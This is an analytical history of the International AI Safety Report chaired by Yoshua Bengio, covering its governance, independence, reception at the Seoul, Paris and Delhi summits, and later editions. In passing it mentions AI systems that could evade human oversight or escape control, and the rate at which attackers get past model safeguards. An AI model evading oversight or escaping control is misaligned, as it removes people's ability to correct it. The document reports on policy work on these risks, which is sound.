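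The Report's procedure is therefore more reliable against purely political objections than when an objection is right and Bengio is wrong. An IPCC author who dismisses a good comment knows that anyone will be able to read it next to the reply. Under the Report's rules, a member who objects can get a footnote, but no one has to explain why the objection was rejected.

The panel does not vote, so the same procedure applies however many members object, and Bengio could in theory overrule all of them. But a report with twenty dissents in the appendix would have little authority with governments, so a large group of members would still have considerable influence over the text.

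### How independent was it?

Bengio's control over the wording protects the Report well from governments in general. They can only nominate panel members, argue with him and record their disagreement. IPCC authors have much less protection when they write their summaries.

The Report is less well protected from AI companies. Companies have no right to nominate authors or see drafts, which is an improvement on von der Leyen's plan to bring them "around the table". But the rules allow their employees to write, advise or sit on the panel as long as the Report discloses their interests. Disclosure lets readers judge a possible bias but doesn't remove it.

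The companies' control over the evidence is a larger weakness. As Pouget and colleagues note, the Report had no way of using confidential data, so it depended on public information. Bengio therefore avoided the problem that secret evidence would have posed for IPAIS, but a company could keep an awkward result out of the Report by not publishing it. He also could not count on results from government tests. Nine companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before release, but that agreement was separate and voluntary, and the Report's writers have no right under its rules to see the findings.

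Accepting sources without peer review can add to the problem. Developers publish many of the most detailed studies of their own models. The report's writers could hardly do without these studies, so they would have to judge for themselves whether a company's account of its own product was "high-quality".

The arrangements are weakest in relation to the sponsor, the UK. Its government chose the Chair, wrote the rules on its own, runs the Secretariat and owns the copyright. Its own scientific adviser was also on the panel, and it had an interest in the success of a project it had presented as a British achievement. At the IPCC, many governments share the costs and agree the procedures.

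The UK did give up the most important power, though, in a public document. If ministers had tried to change a finding, Bengio could have pointed to the rule that gave him the final decision. He was famous and based in Montréal, so his career did not depend on the British government, and his public resignation would have embarrassed it badly. The UK had more freedom to end the project. The rules did not oblige it to pay for another report after 2024, and no other government had promised to take over.

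A report can be free of outside control and still reflect the views of the person in charge, and Bengio publicly supports red lines and mandatory audits. The rules offer some protection against bias by requiring him to present opposing views and allowing panel members to publish their dissents. But he also chooses the writers and senior advisers and has the final say over whether the Report has described a disagreement fairly, a combination of powers that the IPCC would not give one person.

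## The interim report and the Seoul summit

Yoshua Bengio published the interim report on 17 May 2024, about six months after the UK commissioned it and four days before the Seoul summit opened. He and his colleagues found that experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people might lose control of it. In Seoul, ministers "noted" the report and promised to work on more reports like it, but based no commitments on its findings.

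### Seventy-five experts and hundreds of sources

In the full text, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio credits 75 experts besides himself: 16 writers, a scientific lead, 26 senior advisers and the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, 2024). Only 17 of them, the writers and the scientific lead, produced the text. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank, was the lead writer, and Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Bengio's institute, was the scientific lead.

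Half of the 16 writers worked at universities and the rest at research institutes and non-profits. None worked for a leading AI company, although the rules would have allowed it. The senior advisers had quite different views on AI. They included Stuart Russell, who had signed the Oxford and Beijing statements on extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The field is so small that it is hard to keep the people who assess AI apart from those who build or regulate it. Two advisers soon changed jobs, with Paul Christiano joining the US AI Safety Institute and Pascale Fung going to Meta.

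The report's review was much lighter than the IPCC's. The panel commented on the scope at the start and later on a full draft. Five British organisations also gave feedback, including the AI Safety Institute, which housed the Secretariat.

The team assessed hundreds of sources, according to Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, an article for the Canadian business publication The Logic. The UK's rules had asked for "high-quality" sources without defining the term, and the writers now supplied six criteria. A good source should:

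- make an original contribution;
- engage with earlier research;
- discuss objections in good faith;
- describe its methods;
- admit their limitations;
- have influenced other scientists.

The last criterion is a little awkward. To keep up with a fast-moving field, the writers accepted work that had not been peer reviewed, and very new research has not had time to influence anyone.

The interim report also relied heavily on what companies published about their own products. An asterisk in the reference list seems to mark papers, product pages and announcements from AI developers. It appears beside 35 of the first 93 entries, which mostly concern what models can do. Many of these only identify a model, which is harmless. But when the report said that Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, its source was a document by Anthropic, which makes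 Claude.

### What the experts disagreed about

Despite its title, the interim report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, many kinds of tasks. It focuses on systems at least as capable as the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. It leaves out military uses because other international forums dealt with them.

Bengio's team also left out policy and compared only technical ways of reducing risk. The mandate had not settled whether the Report could compare policies, as IPCC reports do. The team noted that open models, which had divided the Bletchley summit, had advantages and disadvantages, but did not discuss these in detail.

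Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train leading models about fourfold each year, a rate that would multiply it by 64 in three years. The interim report projected that, if this trend continued, some models at the end of 2026 would be trained with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest of 2023. Improved methods might use that power 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Shortages of data, chips, money or electricity could slow this progress.

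Experts disagreed about what the extra computing power would achieve. Some thought that more resources and gradual refinements would be enough for rapid progress and would also fix problems such as factual errors. Others thought major advances would need research breakthroughs. Some therefore considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

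The interim report defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. It found that experts broadly agreed the AI of 2024 was not capable enough for this, but disagreed about how plausible it was in future, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. The answers depend partly on what precautions societies take and how well those work.

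The executive summary does not indicate how many experts held each view. IPCC authors would try to attach a phrase such as "very likely" to a finding, but ministers reading this summary learned only that "some experts" expected one thing and "other experts" another. That was probably the honest answer in 2024, and it avoided the artificial consensus that critics of an AI panel had feared, but it was difficult to act on.

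The interim report's findings about AI's abilities are now out of date. In spring 2024 most experts agreed that AI could write short computer programs, hold a conversation over several turns and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. They also agreed that it could not do useful household tasks with a robot, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas. The report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks, and no strong evidence that it helped people develop biological weapons.

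AI systems have since passed several of these limits. By April 2026 the scientists at the London dialogue were citing studies in which models gave people substantial help with virology protocols.

### Ireland's dissent

Ireland used its right to have a differing view printed with the interim report. Its panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public body that funded research, "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative", as Pouget and colleagues quote the dissent. They mention no other dissent, and the report has just one page of differing views.

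The complaint is partly about the mandate, which covered risks but not benefits. A report on the dangers of any technology will sound gloomy. The report is also more balanced than the complaint suggests. The highlights of its summary begin with AI's potential to improve wellbeing and prosperity, and the writers said where evidence of a danger was weak.

Still, writers can discuss risks in a more or less alarming tone, and Bengio and his team warned near the end of the summary that "the stakes are high". Seoighe's objection is hard to judge because it concerns tone rather than a particular finding. At the IPCC, a delegate who found a summary too negative would have had to propose other wording, sentence by sentence.

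The contributors also acknowledged that they still disagreed about "several questions, minor and major", but did not say who disagreed about what. According to the disclaimer, the report did not even represent the views of its Chair, who made the final decision on every sentence. This is presumably standard legal caution.

Other panel members had milder reservations. In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's press release, Australia's Bronwyn Fox called the report "brave and insightful" but hoped that future editions would give more weight to the experience of First Nations peoples. China's Yi Zeng was pleased that the text included his main suggestions, but added that nobody could prevent all the risks it discussed.

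### What governments agreed in Seoul

According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from the 30 countries on the panel, along with the EU and the UN, were to meet on the second day of the summit. They would draw on the interim report to discuss the risks of frontier AI and ways of reducing them, and would consider the next steps for the final version.

The documents they agreed make much less use of it. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces all three outcome documents. None of them is a co-chairs' summary, although the UK had published a chair's summary after Bletchley.

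| Document | Who agreed it | Treatment of the Report | Commitment based on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | No mention | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same leaders | They intend to "leverage and promote" shared scientific understanding through assessments such as the Report | None, but such assessments are to guide policy "where appropriate" |
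| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | They "note" the interim report and "look forward to" the final one | None |

In the main text of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), as published by the UK government, the leaders do not mention the Report. They welcome the OECD's updated principles on AI and a UN resolution, and look forward to a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body. They also welcome the Statement of Intent, an annex on cooperation in safety science that does mention the Report.

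The annex is the most favourable of the three. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders wanted shared assessments to "guide and align" their policies, which is close to what the IPCC does for climate policy. But the statement only expressed an intention, mentioned the Report only as an example of such an assessment, and came from a small group of mostly wealthy countries.

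The ministers represented far more countries and used the weaker verb "note" rather than "welcome". In diplomatic language, to note a document is to acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it, whereas to welcome it implies some approval. The ministers also resolved to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk", but this wording did not commit them to this particular series or settle who would pay for it after 2024.

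The ministers' most important commitment concerned thresholds, the levels of capability at which an AI system would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. They gave two examples: a system that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

The interim report discusses both dangers, but the ministers did not cite it. Citing it would not have shown that the thresholds were urgent, since it found no strong evidence that existing systems helped with biological weapons and broad agreement that these systems could not escape control. The ministers avoided contradicting it by writing that such risks "could" arise. Their officials had presumably also negotiated much of the statement before the report came out, though the panel members had seen a full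 draft.

Three of the countries on the panel are missing from the ministerial statement: Brazil, China and Ireland. China took part in the ministers' discussions in person, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's closing press release. Nothing in the documents suggests that Ireland's absence was connected to its dissent, and the EU signed the statement.

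In the same press release, the UK said the Report would "continue to underpin" a shared approach to AI safety science. None of the three agreed texts gives the Report so large a role, and ministers had only noted it. The claim shows how the UK wanted governments to treat the Report.

### Praise, mostly from contributors

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, praised the report in her speech in Seoul, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Her junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, told the House of Commons on 23 May that finishing it in six months was "an extraordinary achievement", since IPCC reports take five to seven years (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

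The comparison makes the interim report look better than it should, because IPCC authors assess far more research and need governments to approve their summaries. Bengio's team saved time by covering less and having fewer people check the result, and cited the short deadline as a reason for leaving out specialised AI systems. Six months was still very fast for a text that nominees of 30 governments had commented on.

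Bhatti also gave MPs a selective overview of the findings, mentioning disinformation, fraud, disruption to jobs and imbalances of economic power, but not the dispute over loss of control.

The UK government's press release included praise from 13 experts, all of whom had worked on the report as writers, senior advisers or panel members. Andrew Yao called the report "timely and authoritative", and Israel's panel member, Ziv Katzir, thought it was perhaps the most balanced attempt so far to map what would shape AI's future. These comments are good evidence that contributors with different views could accept the text, but not of how outsiders received it.

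Some of them also drew conclusions that the report avoids. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser at Stanford, called on public leaders to act against present harms such as bias and disinformation. John McDermid, an engineer at the University of York, thought the report would be particularly useful to people who wanted to apply the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a serious danger before it is fully proven.

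Hemmadi was more detached, calling the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review". In his summary, it concluded that AI was moving very fast in an unclear direction. He called its concerns "well-worn", which is fair, but a review of existing research should mostly contain familiar concerns. Its value lies in showing which of them are well supported, as the writers did when they noted that there was already good evidence for scams but not for biological attacks.

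Analysts in Washington paid the report little attention. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions it only as something left over from Bletchley. Allen and Adamson thought the summit had at least two substantive outcomes. More countries were setting up AI safety institutes, and governments had agreed that the institutes should work as a network.

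### Four limits, and what the writers could reply

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They found it "sober yet prudent", especially given how little time and money the team had. They also named four limits, which they considered inevitable compromises in such a new and urgent project. One of their co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, had also helped write the interim report, so their assessment was not fully independent.

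Critics objected first to the interim report's narrow scope, which leaves out technologies such as facial recognition. Bengio and his team explained in the report that they had little time, that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest, and that researchers understood its risks less well. They could add that the report, though limited in the systems it covers, discusses a wide range of harms, including job losses, bias, privacy, copyright, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. This is a good answer for a first edition, but lack of time would be a weaker excuse in later ones.

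The report is also limited to risks, while many governments and companies care at least as much about benefits. The writers could defend this choice by citing their mandate and their argument that people will enjoy AI's benefits safely only if someone manages its risks. A full survey of the benefits would also have been a second large project.

This reply is less convincing, because the writers left policymakers to weigh the opportunities against the risks but gave them careful evidence only about the risks. A health minister deciding whether to allow an AI system in hospitals needs to know how many patients it would help as well as how often it makes mistakes.

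Pouget and colleagues also criticised the process as not fully inclusive. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them wealthy, and the UK had set the procedures on its own and given the Chair full editorial control. However, the panel had members from all of the UN's regional groups, from countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and China. According to Bengio, the UK had agreed that the scientists should have "complete independence". Negotiating the rules with 30 governments might well have taken longer than the six months available for the whole report.

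The reply is stronger for the panel than for the writers. Of the 16 writers, 14 worked at institutions in North America or Europe, one at a Hong Kong university and one at Concordia AI. The UK did publish the summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), as its page for the report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, shows. The translations help more people read the summary without giving them a say in the report's content.

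The writers used only published sources. They had no way to accept classified or company-owned data, and no procedure for hearing from the public. Readers can check published sources, though, and arrangements for handling confidential data would have taken time to set up.

But this left the team dependent on companies for much of its evidence. The writers knew this was a problem, and complained that companies often deny independent auditors the access and information needed for a rigorous assessment. Having their Secretariat inside the AI Safety Institute also didn't give them a right to its unpublished test results.

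The UK government planned to take evidence from industry and civil society for the final edition. That would answer the complaint about outside views and might bring in some useful data, but companies would still choose what to submit.

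## The first full report and the Paris summit

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues finished the first full report in time for the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They published it on 29 January under a new name, the International AI Safety Report, and kept the old name as a subtitle. The French had dropped the word "safety" from the name of their meeting, the AI Action Summit. Bengio presented the report several times in Paris, but the governments that signed the summit's final statement did not mention the report in it.

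### A larger team and more reviewers

The full text, which the UK government published, credits 96 experts, up from 75 for the interim report.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, including the two leads | 17 | 30 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 (30 countries, the EU and the UN) | 33 (the OECD added) |
| Chair | Not in the official total | In the official total |
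| Official total | 75 | 96 |
| Outside organisations giving feedback | 5, all British | 33 (19 from civil society, 14 companies) |

Many accounts, including the UK Government's press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, give a figure of 100 experts, which is presumably 96 rounded up. Governments and international organisations nominated only the 33 panel members, who advised. The press release and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) both wrongly describe all of the experts as nominated in this way. If governments had chosen everyone, the Report would have been much more like an intergovernmental body.

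The interim report's writers all stayed on, and 13 more joined. Pouget and colleagues had criticised the process as not fully inclusive, and the new writers did little to change that, since 12 worked at institutions in North America or Europe and the other was independent. The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The OECD's seat went to Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation. The UK also replaced its panel member, the government's chief scientific adviser, with Chris Johnson, who held the equivalent post in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that had commissioned the Report.

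The wider consultation was a bigger improvement. The civil society reviewers came from several countries and included the Carnegie Endowment, the Mozilla Foundation and Türkiye's Artificial Intelligence Policies Association. They also included Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led Australian consultancy, possibly in response to Bronwyn Fox's request for more attention to First Nations peoples.

The 14 companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. The rules had given companies no right to see drafts, so this access was new. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a web page about the report, states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also praises industry's valuable input. It would be more accurate to say that companies had no control over the content, since they could influence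 it by persuading the writers. The rules did not require anyone to publish the comments, so readers cannot tell what the companies asked for or got.

### How the content changed

The full report has a section on open-weight models, whose central components anyone can download. The interim report had covered them only briefly. The full report describes broad agreement that people should judge such a model by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much danger it adds beyond what closed models and other technologies already pose. This gives the two sides of the Bletchley argument a common question, though they may answer it differently.

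The evidence of danger had also grown. The interim report of May 2024 had found no strong evidence that AI helped people develop biological weapons. By December, the full report's writers could cite experiments in which a system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Researchers had also built systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own. The full report added that a real weapon would still take substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research was classified.

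The experts still broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Some thought it implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

The full report was also reorganized for policymakers, with more on gaps in the evidence and on what makes AI risks hard to manage. Its most useful addition was the term "evidence dilemma" for a familiar problem. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared when a risk arrives. The report's example was students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

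Benefits were still outside the scope, so this edition did not answer the main objection, that the Report covered only risks. The Report did acknowledge that AI helps people "most of the time, in most applications", which may have been meant for critics such as Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, who had found the interim report too negative. Seoighe remained on the panel, and the new edition has no section of differing views, so he apparently did not repeat his complaint in print. The tone was not much more cheerful, and the warning that "the stakes are high" now appeared twice in one paragraph.

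Nor did the writers gain access to confidential data, and they complained again that companies share too little, especially before releasing a system.

### Out of date in 55 days

The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. The report came out 55 days after the writing deadline, and its account of what AI could do was already out of date.

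Bengio added a two-page Chair's note at the front. He wrote that o3 had outperformed many human experts on some tests and made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many others had until recently thought out of reach. The results suggested that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that developers could overcome some earlier limitations through "inference scaling", letting a trained model use more computing power on each problem. This is expensive, but the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January had shown that costs could fall.

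Bengio's main concession was that people should read the report's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since the writers finished. He pointed out that earlier advances in science and programming had produced new evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also mentioned possible effects on jobs, energy use and the risk of losing control of AI. He had no evidence about what o3 could do outside tests, and could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

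The report's descriptions of what the best models could do, and the risk assessments that depended on them, dated fastest. The report had already described inference scaling as likely to matter. It had also concluded that progress in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". o3 did not contradict that, but almost no result could have, which also limits the finding's use to a minister who has to plan.

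A yearly schedule is only part of the problem, since a quarterly report that took eight weeks to review and publish could have missed o3 too. But readers have to rely on a yearly report until the next one appears. When the second full report came out in February 2026, the evidence in the first was 14 months old. Bengio tried to shorten the gap with brief updates from October 2025, explaining in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year.

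The Report's governance let Bengio add a note in his own name at short notice. Every government would have had to agree to such a note in an IPCC summary.

### From safety to action

France had begun changing its agenda long before the report came out. In July 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) was already urging Paris to hone its "alternative vision". So the findings of Bengio's team were not the reason France turned away from safety.

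CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes the new name as a move from an exclusive focus on safety towards AI adoption. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three aims: giving many people access to independent, safe and reliable AI, making AI better for the environment, and making global AI governance effective and inclusive. A report on risks could contribute to all three, but it was no longer central, as it might have been at a summit on safety.

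In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, said she wanted to demystify AI in "a shift from science fiction to reality". According to *Leaked*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, she had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction and said there was no evidence for them.

The report supports her only in part. It records agreement among its experts that the AI of the time could not escape human control. But it also describes modest progress towards the abilities an escape would require, and some of the experts thought an escape likely within several years. The biological and cyber findings were even harder to describe as fiction, because they came from experiments on existing systems.

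The report had some support within the French government. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, co-wrote a foreword with Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary. They called the report a "landmark" that laid the foundation for important discussions at the summit. In the UK's press release, Chappaz said the work "must be perpetuated in the long term".

### A week of side events

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a leading French university, on 6 February, as the summit's week of events began (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). He presented it again on 11 February, the second day of the summit proper, at a conference on AI evaluation that a French think tank organised with Microsoft and others, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025).

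Several observers nonetheless thought the hosts had sidelined the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. Other groups hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and companies' safety plans in hotels around the city. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, complains that the summit reduced the report to one of many side events. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the report's treatment with the banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

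All three were sympathetic to Bletchley's aims and disappointed by Paris, but they agree on the basic facts. The UK government's claim that Bengio presented the report "at the AI Action Summit" is accurate if the summit includes the surrounding week, though readers may wrongly infer that leaders gathered to discuss the findings.

### What the final statement leaves out

The final statement does not mention the report. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. In the most relevant passage, the signatories "commend" the role of the earlier summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", meaning companies' promises rather than the assessment that also began at Bletchley.

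Earlier drafts also left out the report. The draft that Transformer leaked, dated 30 January, the day after the report came out, does not mention it, and neither does the 7 February version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Other passages on safety shrank during drafting. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compares the result with an early draft that had promised "clear monitoring" of the companies' commitments. Mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes also disappeared from the text.

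The wording may be weak because so many countries had to agree on it. Jessica Galissaire, a policy specialist, told Euronews (2025) that large groups tend to settle on the smallest common denominator. This would explain why the statement contains few commitments, but not why it omits the report. The ministers in Seoul had "noted" the interim report without making any commitment, and the Paris signatories could have done the same.

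The signatories at the Paris summit reaffirmed their commitment to a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which did not yet exist, but did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which had come out 13 days earlier.

The statement did not mention the Report, but 24 of the 30 countries with a member on the Report's panel signed it, including China, Brazil and Ireland, which had been absent from the ministerial statement in Seoul. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.

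### Indifference more than rejection

The two best-known refusals had little to do with the report. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The UK may still have valued the report, which Kyle had praised two weeks earlier, but it did not cite the report's omission from the statement as a reason for refusing.

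The US rejected AI safety as a subject. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the US had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentioned the UN and the environment, and the US did not sign it. None of the reported conditions concerned the International AI Safety Report. The Trump administration had been in office for only nine days when the report came out, and its predecessor had nominated the American panel member.

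France praised the report in writing but gave it little prominence in practice. Several countries had refused to accept the international assessment of agriculture, but none of the accounts of Paris describes a government disputing this report's findings or withdrawing its panel member. Indifference may have harmed the report more than an attack would have, because a government that disputes a finding has to discuss it.

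Some of the criticism was fairly mild. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio at an event on 9 February that the report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of the 400 pages in Chinese. Hersey treats this as disparagement, but it was fair criticism of a report meant for busy officials, even if the key findings fill only two pages.

In its summary of the summit, AI for Good, a UN-linked initiative, called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the more pragmatic French approach of "tools not rules". This criticism doesn't fit very well, because Bengio's team proposed no rules and spent a large part of the report on technical tools for reducing risk.

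The word "safety" drew stronger objections. An article in Tech Policy Press welcomed the summit's turn away from it, arguing that policymakers who were embarrassed by science-fiction fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them had embraced "AI safety" as a malleable term. The report's new name exposed it to this complaint more than its contents did. Most of its chapters on risk cover subjects such as fraud, bias, jobs, privacy and copyright, and only one covers loss of control.

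### Bengio and his colleagues on the summit

Bengio thought that science showed major risks from AI and that the summit had "missed this opportunity" to take them seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted more urgency. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, was more positive. She thought the right people were having the right conversations in Paris, even if the official results did not show much progress.

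The report's senior advisers were divided too. Stuart Russell called the leaked statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Acemoglu (2025) found the discussions of how to steer AI in a socially useful direction "like a breath of fresh air". McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, was encouraged by the range of people he met. He also heard Bengio present the report and say he was most concerned about the pace of change, which had been significant even since the writers finished.

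Their disagreement suggests that Bengio had not recruited only people who shared his politics, which is mildly reassuring about the report's independence. But his public statements made it harder to keep the report separate from his opinions. At the École normale supérieure, he called for heavier international regulation and said he was most scared that humanity could disappear within ten years. Free Malaysia Today wrote in a caption that the report pushed for "tighter regulations", but that was Bengio's personal view, and the report does not recommend regulation.

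Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that work on the most serious risks should continue through dedicated channels. He thought trying to turn the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals would only produce a confused agenda and diluted results. If he was right, the Report needed an audience that did not depend on the summit's host.

### Uses outside the summit

The writers wanted to inform policy generally, so it matters whether officials use the report in their own countries. The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a modest example of such use, explains in plain language what the report covers and why it matters, and lists the Australian contributors. The government published the page on the day the report came out and updated it in June 2026, so officials still thought the first edition worth recommending after the second had appeared. The page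 is not evidence that the report changed Australian policy.

The advocacy group Encode cited the report's late additions on new AI advances as proof that the tone in Paris was out of touch with the speed of progress.

A citation in a law, a regulator's guidance or a parliamentary debate would be stronger evidence of influence, because it would show that officials regarded the report as a respectable authority. But officials can also cite the report to support a rule they have already decided on. Showing that the report influenced a decision would require something like a draft rule that changed after publication, or a safety threshold that its drafters traced to a particular finding.

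The report's caution makes such influence hard to find. For example, both sides of an argument about regulation can accurately cite the evidence dilemma, supporters for the danger of waiting and opponents for the danger of acting on weak evidence.

The lack of policy analysis adds to the difficulty. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* reports that Bengio and Alondra Nelson, another senior adviser, have themselves described a missing layer between scientific evidence and legislation. They proposed that scientists set out policy options without telling governments which to choose. The IPCC already does something close to this.

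### Who would run the next one

The UK's original rules did not settle what would happen to the Report after this edition. The UK later agreed with the participating countries that it would keep providing the Secretariat until they agreed on a suitable long-term international home. Bengio was to continue as Chair for 2025. According to the UK's press release, the choice of a home might be informed by discussions under the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and in the network of AI safety institutes.

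This kept the project going, but the announcement set no deadline for finding the Secretariat a home and included no plan for sharing the costs. If the countries could not agree, the Secretariat would stay in London for as long as the UK was willing to pay. Bengio's position was less secure because he had only a one-year extension, so the question of who should have the final say over the text would soon come up again. The writers had also not yet decided what future editions would cover.

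The Paris signatories did not address which institution should host the Report. They asked for efforts on AI governance to complement each other and avoid duplication, which could become an argument against keeping the Report once the UN had its own panel. The Report has since moved slightly away from the British government, which has withdrawn it from its official website. The Report and its updates now have their own site.

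## The second full report and the Delhi summit

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published two short updates in late 2025 and the second full report on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit in Delhi. The United States had backed the first full report but not the second. Later that month, the country endorsed the summit's declaration, which mentions neither the Report nor frontier AI.

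### The Key Updates

OpenAI's o3 had overtaken the first full report before publication, and Bengio could only add a note. His team now introduced Key Updates, short reports on the biggest changes between full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards. They came out on 15 October and 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

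The October update reported that the best AI systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18-minute tasks a year earlier. The November update reported that skilled attackers who tried ten times could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, although the rate was falling. AI developers had supplied the figures on attacks, so the updates still depended on companies for some of their evidence.

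The updates made the series more frequent, but not much quicker to reflect new evidence. Some of the main figures in the October update dated from August, a delay about as long as the 55 days in which the first full report had fallen out of date. But readers no longer had to wait a year for the next correction. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In January 2025 these were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them daily.

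The updates received a lighter review than a full report. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both, and each lists 23 senior advisers. Neither lists any reviewers from civil society or industry, whereas 33 outside organisations had commented on the first full report. The first update acknowledges comments from only five named people, and the second from three. The lighter review probably saved time, but it gave fewer outsiders a chance to catch mistakes.

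### A narrower report

The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had 33 writers, three more than the first. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing. Again, none of the writers worked for a leading AI company. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, appears to have worked at an institution outside Europe and North America, so the earlier complaint about who writes the Report still applies.

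Thirty civil society organisations and 18 companies, now including OpenAI, reviewed the draft, up from 19 and 14. About 70 people also reviewed parts of it informally, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-written the IPAIS proposal. At least five of the civil society organisations, such as the Carnegie Endowment and SaferAI, each employed one of the writers, so they were not complete outsiders.

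Bengio narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The new edition no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright. It keeps fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs, and has a section on human autonomy. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the new UN Panel. Pouget and colleagues had proposed a similar division in 2024, with a broad UN report and a narrow one by independent academics. The change did, however, give anyone who already thought the Report too narrow more reason to object.

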